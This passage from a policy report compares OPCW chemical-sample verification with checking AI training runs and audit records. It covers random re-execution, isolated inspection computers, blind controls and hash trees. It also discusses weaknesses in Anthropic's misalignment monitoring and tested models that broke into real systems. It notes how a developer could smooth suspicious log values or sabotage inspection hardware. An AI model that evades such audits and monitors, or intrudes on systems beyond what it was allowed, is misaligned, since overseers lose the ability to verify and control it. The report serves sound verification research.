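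These results are roughly what random sampling would produce, since ten random checks miss a run that is 10% fabricated about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Catching 95% of such runs would take 29 checks. The system wrongly rejected six of the 135 honest image classifiers and no other honest runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot invented runs from the developer's reported statistics, without re-running anything. A randomly chosen invented run looked more suspicious than a genuine one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A plausible-looking log is therefore very weak evidence that a run was genuine.

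The main limitation is the size of the models tested. The largest had about 500,000 weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 800,000 times as many. Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole check cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, because the inspector had to train a complete model to set the tolerance. At the same ratio, checking a $100 million run would cost $150 million to $230 million. Inspectors of large models would need exact replay or a cheaper way to set tolerances.

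Xia and colleagues worked with larger models and used a system that looks for unusual values in the developer's log. It is more likely to check those steps, but still checks some others at random. Compared with purely random sampling, this cut the typical audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests designed to catch altered learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). In a test designed to catch skipped steps, the audit took 38% longer. The system had flagged 9 of 15 altered learning rates as unusual, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps.

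The savings are probably a best case, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had falsified. A developer who knew the system could also smooth out unusual values in the log. Inspectors should treat unusual values as a reason for extra checks, and keep enough random checks to catch a cheat whose log looks normal.

### Bringing the laboratories to the weights

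The OPCW can require a laboratory to return what remains of a chemical sample, but a laboratory that returned a disk of model weights could keep a perfect copy, which its government could use, modify or pass on. Removing the developer's name would not prevent this, because the weights would work just as well without it. The American and Indian bans on exporting chemical samples are debatable, but a similar ban on exporting weights would be easy to defend.

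The isolated computers that Cankaya proposes would act as laboratories inside the developer's data centre, much like the IAEA's on-site laboratory for testing plutonium at Rokkasho. The three systems, one for each side and one for a third party, might fit in three server racks. Each receives the same files, the digital counterpart of a split sample, so if their results differ, the likely cause is the computers or their software.

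Each side would use a small, simple, trusted computer to supervise a faster, untrusted one. The small computer would send the fast one the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged machine would have to do the computation rather than repeat the answer.

The requirement that the systems agree resembles the OPCW's two-laboratory rule, except that one of the "laboratories" belongs to the accused party. That party could block any unwelcome result by having its system disagree, then blame a software bug. Cankaya proposes investigating every disagreement, but there is still no procedure for doing so.

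Unlike the OPCW, which takes its own portions of a sample, AI inspectors would hold only hashes of the developer's files. They could retest old evidence with better software only if the developer had kept those files.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a shared data centre that both sides have checked, along with specialised monitoring hardware in other data centres. One shared site would be easier to guard than many small ones, but developers would have to send their secrets there. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

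Cryptographic proofs that might eventually replace these computers are also advancing. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use, but the system does not cover training. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that refers to computing, proving one response in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9.5% to the computing needed to run the model.

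### Who builds and checks the equipment

In Cankaya's design, each side supplies its own computer, built from chips made in its own country. Both sides inspect simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and one-way data links. These parts should be easy to replace, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning. A precedent in nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system researchers built to analyse measurements of a warhead and show inspectors only a yes or no.

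Few countries can make advanced chips, so most states would have to rely on an ally or an international agency for a computer that met this standard. The third system would also add little protection if it used the same chips and software as one of the others.

The developer also faces a risk, because the inspectors' computer handles weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A sabotaged computer might leak one bit with each deliberate error, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to allow. Either side could also secretly rehearse an attack on a replica. Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the computers, power them or feed them data securely.

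### Proficiency tests and blind controls

Cankaya says the system needs testing to identify its typical false alarms. The schemes in the rest of this passage would go further. They are inferences from the OPCW's methods and are not part of Cankaya's design.

An international body could designate laboratories by approving each team together with its hardware and software, and could suspend a laboratory that performs badly on a test. The approval should cover a specific software version, since an update might change the results.

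For a proficiency test, the organisers could train a small model and prepare several versions of its training record. One version would be honest, while others might hide skipped steps, undeclared data or extra computing. Each laboratory would have to find the false segments and submit its evidence, and a laboratory that made a false accusation would fail, as at the OPCW. The organisers could start with the falsified runs that Nguyen and colleagues made, though independent organisers should add kinds of cheating that the participants don't expect.

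To show with 95% confidence that a laboratory wrongly rejects fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest segments, the test's organisers would have to give it about 3,000 of them and see it reject none. A test this large is more practical with files than with soil samples, because the organisers can send the same files to every laboratory.

Blind controls would test the laboratories during a real inspection. A known-compliant run would serve as the blank and a known-violating run as the control sample. Making them look real is difficult, because a laboratory would immediately recognise a small practice model among segments from a huge one.

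The best controls would therefore come from the developer's own model. Inside the isolated system, a program approved by both sides could start from a recorded state and compute a few new steps correctly to make a segment known to be compliant. It could then skip one of those steps to make a violating version. If the laboratories caught all of ten planted violations, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the laboratories would miss fewer than about 26% of such violations. To get that figure below 5%, the laboratories would have to catch all of 59 planted violations.

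Whoever held the list of which samples were controls would have to commit to it before testing began. Otherwise, a developer's ally could dismiss a real violation as a control. The OPCW says Russia made the opposite mistake over BZ, by taking a control for a real finding.

### Audit records and withheld examples

Inspectors can't settle every question by re-running a computation, so they may also need transcripts of safety tests and logs from systems that monitor a model while it runs. A recent review shows how hard these records are for outsiders to check.

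In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, was low. In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

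An outside reader can check METR's reasoning against the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has a long appendix on monitoring. The reader also knows that the terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto or redact it. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change before publication.

The reader can't see the withheld examples or judge whether METR interpreted them fairly. METR itself worked only from the internal report, much like having a laboratory's written results without the sample, so it could not tell whether Anthropic had chosen typical examples.

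Hashes could help a little. If Anthropic hashed each passage of the internal report and published the root of the hash tree, it could later release a withheld example and prove that METR had seen the same text. But this would not show that the example was typical or even accurate.

METR had better terms when it later reviewed a different part of the same report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

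It is also hard to know whether a set of audit records is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

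Anthropic found this gap itself and reported it, but an outside reviewer who received only the original 141,000 transcripts might never have noticed it. A hash tree of every transcript, made as the tests ran, would give the reviewer a fixed list to compare with what the company handed over. The list would still omit any test that nobody logged.

Random sampling would not help much because the incidents were so rare. If each of the four incidents appeared in a single transcript, a random sample of one million transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have to search the whole collection and test their search by planting transcripts of known incidents in the collection.

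The table shows how far the digital counterparts had developed by late 2026.

| Physical practice | Digital counterpart | What it would need | Readiness in 2026 | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, coded sample | Signed hash with an outside timestamp | Proof that the record matches what the chips did | In use for some published models, but not for inspecting training | Published proposals |
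| Laboratory analysis | Re-execution of random segments | Full saved states, plus exact replay or an agreed tolerance | Works for very small models and some fine-tuning | Published experiments |
| Split sample | Identical files for several computers | Isolated computers and a developer that keeps its files | Working draft | Cankaya |
| Agreement between two laboratories | Agreement between three independently built systems | Different suppliers and a procedure for disagreements | Working draft | Cankaya |
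| Analysis at the site | Isolated computers in the developer's data centre | Guards, inspectable optical parts and protection against leaks | Working draft, with older nuclear precedents | Cankaya |
| Designated laboratories | Approved teams, hardware and software | An international body to approve and suspend them | Idea only | Inferred from OPCW practice |
| Proficiency test | Graded set of honest and falsified records | Independent organisers and varied kinds of cheating | Researchers have made suitable test runs | Inferred from OPCW practice |
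| Blank and control sample | Known-compliant and known-violating segments | Realistic controls and a key fixed in advance | Idea only | Inferred from OPCW practice |
| Custody log and list of samples | Hashed list of all transcripts, with redactions marked | Complete logging and access for reviewers | Tools exist, but access varies between reviews | Inferred from custody practice |
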